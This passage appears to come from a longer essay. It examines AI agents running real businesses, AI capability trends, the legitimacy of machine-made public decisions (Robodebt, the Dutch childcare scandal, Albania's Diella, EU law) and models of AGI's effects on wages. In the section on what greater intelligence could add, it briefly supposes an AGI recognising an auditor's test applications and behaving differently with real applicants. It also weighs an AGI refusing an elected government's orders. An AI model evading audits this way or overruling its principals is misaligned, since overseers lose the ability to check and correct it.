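In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock and the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted the shop would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

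The best-known figure for Luna's losses is probably wrong. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, put the loss at $62,000 in four months, but that seems to be the amount Luna had left. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* cites a report in the German magazine Der Spiegel that just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained. The local news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, gave the balance as $60,000. Luna had therefore used about $40,000, some of which presumably paid for stock that was still on the shelves.

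The shop had taken about $25,000 from 800 sales, an average of $31 each. The AI's computing cost about $26,000, or roughly $32 per sale, not including the cost of the goods.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the original idea as letting an agent run a business with no human input, but Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI called Luna, had plenty of it. According to Luna's responses to Sherwood News, major strategic decisions went to a board for approval. Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was the one in charge, with an AI keeping a checklist alongside him. In the same interview, which Slashdot quotes, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off.

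Luna's most publicised decision, to dismiss a worker, was also made partly by people. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

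A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm the same month did no better. Its manager, an agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini, set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a month Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, for $5,700 in sales. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many of those days, the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

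These businesses are weak evidence about whether an AI manages worse than a person, because Andon Labs didn't open a matching shop with a human manager. Many new shops lose money in their first months. The individual mistakes are more informative:

| What happened | What was missing | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Mona forgot its past orders and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff | Memory | A stock database |
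| Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster | Eyesight | A better vision model, or a note |
| Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove | A fact about the kitchen | An equipment list |
| Luna wanted no price labels, so customers would have to phone it to ask | A sense of what shoppers want | Staff ignored the instruction and put labels on |
| Luna priced a book at $48 over a printed price of $25 | Commercial sense, or a check of the label | A pricing rule |

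The first three are mostly failures of skill, and ordinary software could prevent at least the one involving gloves. Mona's response to the eggs was worse than the order. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven and the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also replaced fresh tomatoes that kept spoiling with 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones, which keep longer but are unsuitable for sandwiches.

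The missing price labels are closer to a failure of judgement. Luna had no rule saying that customers dislike phoning to ask what a candle costs, but anyone who has bought a candle would hardly need one. Premise 2 looks right here, since the remedy was a shop assistant with general knowledge of shopping. But the job required far less than the full range of an educated adult's abilities.

### Long tasks, forecasts and office work

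Luna's model wasn't the strongest available even in September, and the strongest models have improved quickly. The evaluator METR tracks this progress with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

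Huxiu reports, without naming a source, that GPT-6 can complete 12-hour tasks with 50% reliability but only 70-minute tasks with 80% reliability. A 50% success rate would be alarming in a grid operator, and raising the odds of success from even to four to one makes the manageable task about ten times shorter. If the pattern continued, odds of sixteen to one, or 94%, would limit the model to tasks of about seven minutes. This is an extrapolation, but it may help explain how a model can finish a day's programming and still be unfit to look after a shop unsupervised.

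The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

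The tasks come from one organisation, so the sample is small, and an employee's standard is higher than many workplaces get. The test is still a fair one for premise 3, which compares machines with the people now doing the job.

AI has done much better at forecasting. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that no AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

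In the reservoir example, these systems could probably estimate the chance of a dry autumn about as well as a professional, but somebody would still have to tell them how much to value the salmon.

### Work that is easy to check and work that isn't

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capability.

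Simple probability explains part of such a gap. Suppose a model gets a task right half the time, and its attempts are independent. If a program can check each answer, four attempts will produce at least one correct answer 94% of the time, and the program will pick it out. Without a check, there is no way to choose between the four answers. Epoch's finding that models overrate their own work suggests they can't yet be trusted to choose. Automatic checks also make training easier, because a developer can reward a model for millions of correct answers without employing anyone to read them.

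The distinction is less clear for managing resources. Anyone can check a shop's profit, yet Luna did badly. Profit takes time to show, it depends on the weather and the neighbours as well as the manager, and a real shop can't be reset for another try. Vending-Bench gives a model a similar goal and lets a developer repeat a whole year of trading as often as necessary. Models made money there well before they could do it reliably in a real shop. Feedback would be slower still for a national budget, where the results of a school-building programme take twenty years to appear.

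The gap could grow even as models improve at both kinds of task, and METR found that they are getting better at hard-to-score tasks. Claude Fable's 82% is also not far from an employee's standard. The record therefore shows that success on checkable tasks is a poor guide to when models will be able to do open-ended work, but not that they will remain unable to do it.

AI seems to have advanced unevenly, task by task, whereas we would expect a single threshold to bring its abilities more or less together. Narrow programs were dispatching power stations and matching kidneys years before any language model could run a vending machine. In 2026, bots caught up with professional forecasters while Mona was still losing money on sandwiches. This unevenness counts against the "only" in premise 2 wherever people can turn a task into something a program can solve.

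Weak memory explains Mona's gloves and Luna's forgotten attendance policy, but it wouldn't explain the Cybertruck, and a stock database could deal with the gloves today. A defender of the threshold could still argue that memory is a common cause of failure, so a model with a dependable memory might improve at many management jobs at once. That could well happen, and the people who had those jobs would feel that a threshold had been crossed.

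## When machines may take public decisions: legitimacy, law and practice

Traffic lights direct the public without any intelligence, and a driver who ignores a red light can be fined. The light's authority comes from a traffic law that a parliament passed, and the driver can argue in court that the light was stuck. A machine therefore doesn't need general intelligence before it may direct people. Premise 4 of the threshold claim is that whatever can do the job as well as present people and institutions may take over the decision. Even if a machine ran a treasury without any of Luna's or Mona's mistakes, the conclusion that it may govern would still depend on this premise.

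### Judging a ruler by results

One defence of premise 4 is that a government earns legitimacy, its right to rule, only by the good it does, so whoever would do more good has the better claim. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, makes roughly this argument for Diella, an AI system that he presented as a cabinet minister in 2025 and wants to use against corruption in public contracts. Koha, a Kosovan news outlet, quotes him as saying that it is hard to be totally fair in "a country of cousins", and a program has no relatives to favour. According to DW, an avatar of Diella told parliament that September, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function".

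The philosopher David Estlund set out the general form of this argument to resist it. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* restates it in steps. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them. Some people know better than others how to reach the better ones. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority. Estlund calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". Replacing "people" with "machines" turns the argument into a case for machine rule.

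The first step works well for bribery, since nearly everyone agrees that less of it would be better, but badly for Parson's four numbers, on which people can disagree even when they agree on all the facts. Danaher adds that someone who cared only about results might have to approve of treating witnesses cruelly if it made verdicts more accurate.

The argument from results also needs more procedure than it seems to. A machine that governs because it gets the best results loses its claim to govern when it stops getting them, so someone else has to measure the results and have the power to dismiss the machine. Premise 4 also covers only a machine that does *as well* as present institutions, and equal results give no reason to change rulers, except perhaps to save money.

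### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Other philosophers think legitimacy depends on how a government reaches its decisions, whatever the results. On this view, people must be able to understand, contest and remove whoever rules them. Danaher, a legal philosopher, thinks both results and procedure matter, and his best-known argument is about procedure.

By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can interact with it. He isn't describing a robot coup. In a tax office, for example, a program might select people to audit only when an official asks, or it might issue summonses that officials can override, or it might do everything by itself. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

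1. A legitimate way of making public decisions has to let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

It is unclear how much citizens must understand to satisfy the first premise. They might know that a program picks out likely tax evaders but not what it looks for. Danaher thinks this is too little, because treating citizens as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though they don't need to know every line of the code.

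Present governments would struggle to meet this standard. Few taxpayers could explain how their tax office chooses whom to audit or how a central bank sets interest rates. A contributor to Public Finance's *Machinery of government* makes the same point about individual officials, saying that with a human decision "we wouldn't know what was inside their 'black box' either". Danaher replies that relying on experts is a compromise we should escape if we can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

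If governments that most citizens can't follow are legitimate now, legitimacy can't require every citizen to understand every decision. But those governments have judges, auditors, journalists and opposition politicians who can demand reasons and check them. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that someone independent of the decision-maker must be able to understand the decision, and that the people it affects must be able to use that understanding to challenge it.

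Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon warehouses that store each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers understand the purpose of the arrangement, but they can't find anything without a computer program. He expects public administration to develop in the same way, for three reasons. Companies and agencies keep their programs secret. Systems that learn from data develop rules that even their programmers can't always explain. And each program runs on top of many others, so hardly anyone has the time to understand the whole.

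Secrecy is a choice that a parliament can forbid. The difficulty of explaining learned rules has changed since Danaher wrote, because a language model will now give reasons for any decision, though they may not be the real ones. An auditor can sometimes test them. If a system attributes a refused building permit to flood risk, the auditor can submit the same application for a plot on higher ground. A second refusal would show that flood risk had not decided the outcome. Nobody can rerun a planning officer's decision in this way, so in this respect a machine may be easier to check than a person.

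Danaher considers several ways to keep people involved, and doubts that any would be enough by itself. If the law required human review, citizens and courts would still depend on experts to tell them what the program had done, which would replace rule by algorithm (algocracy) with rule by experts (epistocracy). Giving everyone a personal AI assistant might make things worse. In the human-computer chess teams of his day, strong players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often. A citizen whose assistant approves of the budget may just be deferring to the assistant as well as to the program that drew up the budget.

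Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. Tax offices are short of staff, and a program can find evasion they would miss. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated decisions could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, but warns that programmers can build the same bias into the program.

### What greater intelligence could add

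An AGI could probably explain a tax bill better than any official, in any language and at any hour. But its best plans might depend on reasons that no person could follow, and citizens would then have to choose between a better plan and one they could check. Auditing might also become less reliable, because a system able to recognise an auditor's test application could pass the test and treat real applicants differently.

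An AGI could hear millions of appeals without a queue. However, an appeal from one copy of a system to another isn't independent if both reason in the same way, because the second would probably repeat the first's mistakes. A grower who lost an orchard because of the first decision would want a judge who could reach a different conclusion.

A ruler's intelligence does not give people the power to remove that ruler. A government that loses an election leaves office because the law requires it and the courts and the army expect it. Removal also has to be practical, and if no official remembers how to run the water supply, voters cannot dismiss the machine that runs it without losing their water. A more capable machine may therefore be harder to remove, because people lose more by doing without it.

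The most promising reply to Danaher is to have voters choose the aims and let the machine work out how to achieve them, much as civil servants do for ministers. Banks, Atreides and Parson all favour some version of this. The weakness is that aims are vague. A machine told to shorten hospital waits could add surgeons or tighten the rules about who may join the queue. Voters keep control only if a parliament can see which method the machine has chosen and reverse that choice.

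Under these conditions a machine might well have legitimate authority. A town could vote to let an AI set its parking charges for four years, with published reasons, a human appeals panel and another vote at the end. The AI's authority would come from the town's consent and the town's power to withdraw it, and a narrow program could have authority on the same terms. Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands, because a machine's ability gives people a reason to appoint it, but they still have to do so.

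### Robodebt

Governments have already automated some decisions about individuals, and two of the best-documented attempts went badly wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. A program compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the program spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

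In an invented case with simplified rules, a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $200. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. But the program averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight. It calculates that she received $400 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and bills her for $5,200.

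Officials had used averages before, but they had usually made further checks, such as asking employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Removing the checks made reviews cheap, and their number rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2023 a royal commission under Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

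Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging people's incomes didn't fit social security law. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against it in several individual cases. The department didn't appeal to the level of the tribunal that published its decisions, and it went on averaging other people's incomes, so each successful appeal helped only the person who had brought it.

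### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits, mostly in the 2010s. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, compared with early estimates of about 26,000. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

A risk model was only part of the cause. The tax authority used it from 2013 to score applications for the likelihood of error or fraud, based on what it had learned from earlier cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why the model had picked them. Automation made discrimination seem neutral, which is the reverse of what Zarsky hoped for.

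The repayment rule caused much of the harm. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document a €200 contribution of their own might have to repay all of it. Officials also came to suspect many families without using the risk model, when they investigated a childcare agency and treated all its customers as suspects.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

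### Weak AI, bad rules or missing accountability

The limits of AI explain very little of Robodebt's failure, because the scheme needed only simple arithmetic. An AGI would surely have spotted the flaw in the averaging, but the government's own lawyers spotted it too, and another warning would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on it. An AGI that refused to send the letters would have stopped the scheme, but it would also have been overruling an elected government. Few people would want to give it that power because of one case in which the result would have been good.

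The AI contributed more to the harm in the Netherlands, where a better model might have sent fewer innocent parents for review. It would still have sent some, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined them.

Bad rules started both scandals, and a lack of accountability let them continue for years. Automation made them worse because each wrong decision took so little work. An office that has to telephone an employer before each claim will also make mistakes, but slowly enough for complaints to expose the problem before it affects many people.

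These cases count against the hope that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because both governments already had the information they needed to stop, and their citizens had no quick way to make them use it. But the cases don't prove that people should take every decision, since people wrote and defended both rules.

### Diella and Albania's procurement

Diella, Albania's "AI minister", has so far had less power than either of those programs. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website for official documents. When it was appointed, NDTV reported that it had helped issue 36,600 documents and provide nearly 1,000 services, and that the government gave no details of human oversight.

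The legal position is more ordinary than the title suggests, because Rama himself "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry under a decree of 19 September 2025, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. The piece places him in a line of promoters going back to 2017, when a Russian YouTuber petitioned to put the voice assistant Alisa on the presidential ballot. There is no sign that the YouTuber ever tried to register the candidacy.

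By August 2026 Diella had not yet started work on public contracts. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that it would eventually help to evaluate tenders, and that the government had promised auditable decisions but hadn't fully explained how this would work. Prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, though Diella's own development wasn't among the suspect contracts. The case is still awkward for Rama's argument that Diella has no cousins to favour, because its programmers have relatives who could benefit.

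Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations gave a more favourable assessment in December 2025, crediting Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Their assessment is hard to reconcile with the later reports, unless they were referring to help with paperwork.

The government's statements in November 2026 differ on AI's role in public procurement. Aleksi (2026), in *"IA do të jetë ndryshim loje", Rama nga Parisi*, reported Rama's aim of running procurement entirely with AI. A week later, Rama attended the launch of a new centralised purchasing system, where Diella's job was to help businesses, according to Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). In its account of the launch, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's Media and Information Agency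 promised that technology would support every stage of the process but people would make the decisions. In another notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the agency reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn. People therefore still appear to choose Albania's contractors.

### AI that drafts and advises

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Two months later the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Under both plans, people would still make the final decisions.

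Human approval alone doesn't answer the procedural objection, though. Emirati citizens can't vote out the rulers who approve the laws, and the elected half of the federal council can only advise. Citizens' power to contest a law is much the same whether a person or a program drafts it.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters before its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed that ChatGPT had written it. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, and that its top lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough". The Porto Alegre councillors could read the whole text before they voted, so ChatGPT's authorship does not seem to have made the ordinance less legitimate. That reasoning would not apply to a department that produced drafts faster than its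 staff could read them.

Ukraine has gone furthest in letting software finish a task, but only for routine work. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) describes an "agent-based state" in which citizens can get advice, and receive some services in full, by chatting with an assistant called Diia.AI.

| Government | Announced aim | Known role of the AI |
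|---|---|---|
| Albania | Procurement run entirely by AI | Helps with documents and assists businesses |
| United Arab Emirates | AI throughout lawmaking | Drafts and advises |
| United States (transport) | Faster regulations | Drafts for staff to check |
| Ukraine | An "agent-based state" | Completes some routine services |

Robodebt had more real power over people than anything in this table, and nobody called it a minister.

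### What European law requires

European law has restricted automated decisions since a 1995 directive, which Danaher discusses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has since replaced that restriction. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions made with the person's explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

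Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seems an organisation could avoid it by employing someone to click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By this reasoning, Article 22 might still have applied when a Dutch official accepted a risk score without knowing its basis.

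The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including ones that assess people's eligibility for public benefits or help judges apply the law. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer has to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override it or switch it off. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the amendment was in force.

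These rules protect individuals from particular decisions, and would have given Robodebt's victims grounds for a challenge. They do much less to limit the wider use of machines in government. Article 22 covers individuals, not companies, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include judging tenders, so Diella could probably choose a road builder without breaking either rule, even if Albania were already in the EU. Neither rule would stop a finance ministry from adopting whatever budget an AI proposed. National constitutions govern that, mostly by requiring a vote in parliament, but they don't require members to understand the budget they vote on.

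### What the United States and China put in writing

The AI Act doesn't cover systems built only for military use, where a wrong decision could do the most harm. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

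China's account was more general. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes it as calling for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. By comparison, the White House's published summary of Xi's meeting with President Biden in November 2024 said that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

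Even a written promise that humans will take part in decisions could mean very little. An officer takes part when he has ten seconds to approve a target that a program has selected, and Dutch officials took part when they reviewed risk scores without knowing the reasons for them.

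## What AGI would do to output, wages and jobs

AGI could change what people's work is worth even if the law kept people in charge of every public decision. Economists have modelled economies where machines can do all or nearly all human work. Their forecasts range from a rise in income that few people would notice to unlimited growth before 2060. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about whether some necessary tasks will always need people and how quickly the supply of machines can grow.

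### Automating half of the work

Suppose a builder finishes one house a year, spending six months on design and permits and six on construction. If AI makes the design and permits 100 times faster, they take less than two days. Construction still takes six months, so the builder finishes 1.98 houses a year.

If *A* is the speed of the automated work and *B* is the speed of the rest, then:

output = 1 / (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*B*)

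| Speed of automated work (*A*) | Speed of other work (*B*) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.92 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

While *B* stays at 1, output cannot rise above 2, however large *A* becomes. If machines take over construction as well and *B* also reaches 100, the limit disappears and output rises a hundredfold.

Economists call tasks like construction weak links because they limit total output even when other tasks become much more productive. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times more productive, because most of the user's work is not computing.

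The limit of 2 is a little too low, since it assumes the architects have nothing to do once AI replaces them. If they all retrained as builders and construction went twice as fast, output could approach 4 but not exceed it.

Under the same formula, if each kind of work is paid what it adds to output, construction's share of income rises from 50% to 99% as *A* goes from 1 to 100. Builders can therefore earn much more when other jobs are automated, until machines can do construction too.

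### How much the weak links slow growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the American economy. Let *s* be the share of GDP that goes to some group of tasks. If machines became infinitely productive at those tasks and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. In the house example, *s* and σ are both one half, which gives the factor of 2. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

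| Work that machines do with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Mental work (assumed to be a third of GDP) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The results depend heavily on σ, especially in the last row. If σ were 1 or more, infinite productivity at even one task would make output infinite. That seems absurd for software, which is one reason to think σ is below 1, but we still don't know whether it is closer to 0.3 or 0.75.

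OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at "most" economically valuable work, but long-run growth depends more on whether machines can do all of it than on how well they do most of it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even if machines could do 95% of all tasks infinitely well, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the other 5%. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at about 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night and running a kindergarten class.

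Jones and Tonetti also simulate how quickly machines might take over the remaining tasks. Automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines and lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are then 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration.

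In the model, if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result means only that nothing in the model limits growth once machines can do every essential task.

A weak point in the paper's historical analysis is that Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". Based on its answers, they estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The slower forecast is tuned to the 3.6 figure, so it is much less certain than a number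 like 2.5% suggests.

Many people who work on AI expect far more growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. The post gives Jones and Tonetti's fastest forecast for 2040 as 13%, but their March 2026 draft had just under 10%, so their forecast changed within months.

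Weak links may slow the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. An AI that is superb at software and poor at everything else would add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how pay changes as machines take over more tasks. The model ranks tasks by how difficult they are for machines. It assumes that people can do every task and that machines can do only those below a certain level of difficulty, which rises each year.

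Suppose an economy has ten machines for every worker, and one machine does as much of an automated task as one worker would. While many tasks still need people, workers are scarce and earn more than machines. When machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, about 91%, each automated task has as many machines as each human task has workers. Beyond that point, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks require, so some have to do the same work as machines, and competition lowers every worker's pay to what a machine earns.

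In general, with *K* machines and *L* workers, labour stays scarce only while

share of tasks that machines can do < *K* / (*K* + *L*)

Wages start to fall before the economy reaches this limit. In Korinek and Suh's calculation for ten machines per worker and tasks that substitute poorly for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as that share rises another eight percentage points. A worker in this economy could benefit from automation for decades and wrongly conclude that wages would not fall.

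Wages can collapse before automation is complete, but they don't fall to zero, because a machine that does the same work also earns something. The collapse isn't inevitable, since building more machines makes workers scarce again. With 99 machines per worker, the limit rises from 91% to 99%. The outcome depends on whether automation reduces the number of tasks that need people faster than investment adds machines for people to work alongside.

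If some tasks always remain for people, the long-run result depends on how fast the share of such tasks shrinks. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for saving, depreciation and so on, it works out as follows:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that need people | Long-run wages |
|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Grow at twice that rate |
| Between 9% and 18% | Grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes |
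| More than 18% | Fall to what a machine earns |

The 18% is how fast the stock of machines can grow in the model. A fall of 1% a year gives wage growth of 2%, roughly what rich countries have had for a century. The 18% is very generous, because it assumes that machines produce half their own value in output every year. If machines were less productive, investment would be slower and wages would collapse at a lower rate of automation.

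If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where this takes five years, wages collapse after about three, and growth then settles at 18% a year. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves some very hard ones. Wages also collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

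Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of all income. Even in their gradual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years and fall to the machine level after about 25, because the shortage discourages people from building more machines.

### Paying people what it would cost to replace them

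Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, but not about workers' share of income. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing. That amount can be enormous, so unlike Replacement AI, this AGI does not have to be cheaper than people. It can compete with them in practice only as computing becomes more plentiful.

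Once machines do all the work that growth depends on, a worker is worth the computing that he or she saves. In an invented economy, replacing a bookkeeper takes 1 unit of computing and replacing a surgeon takes 5. With 100 bookkeepers and 20 surgeons, the workforce is equivalent to 200 units. All the numbers below follow from adding these to the computing in data centres:

| Computing in data centres | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
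|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| 19,800 | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |

Nobody's pay has fallen, but output has grown fiftyfold and workers have received none of the increase. This is what Restrepo means by labour's share of income tending to zero. The surgeon may still live comfortably on a wage worth five units of computing.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level. If they did, some workers could move to an AGI-free zone and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone would also need land and energy, and the owners of data centres would bid for both. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources too.

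Restrepo's result guarantees that wages under AGI won't fall below those in an economy without computing. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages can fall by 85%, because they fall from a peak that partial automation made possible to the level of an economy without any automation. People today already earn more because of the machines they work with, and Restrepo's guarantee doesn't protect that part of their pay.

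His guarantee covers only the total, so particular groups can lose. If scarce computing limits automation, machines take over gradually and workers have time to change tasks. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can automate a task overnight. When AI takes over translating novels, a translator can switch to legal documents if AI can't yet do those. Once AI takes over legal documents too, the translator's wage drops suddenly to the cost of the computing that does the work.

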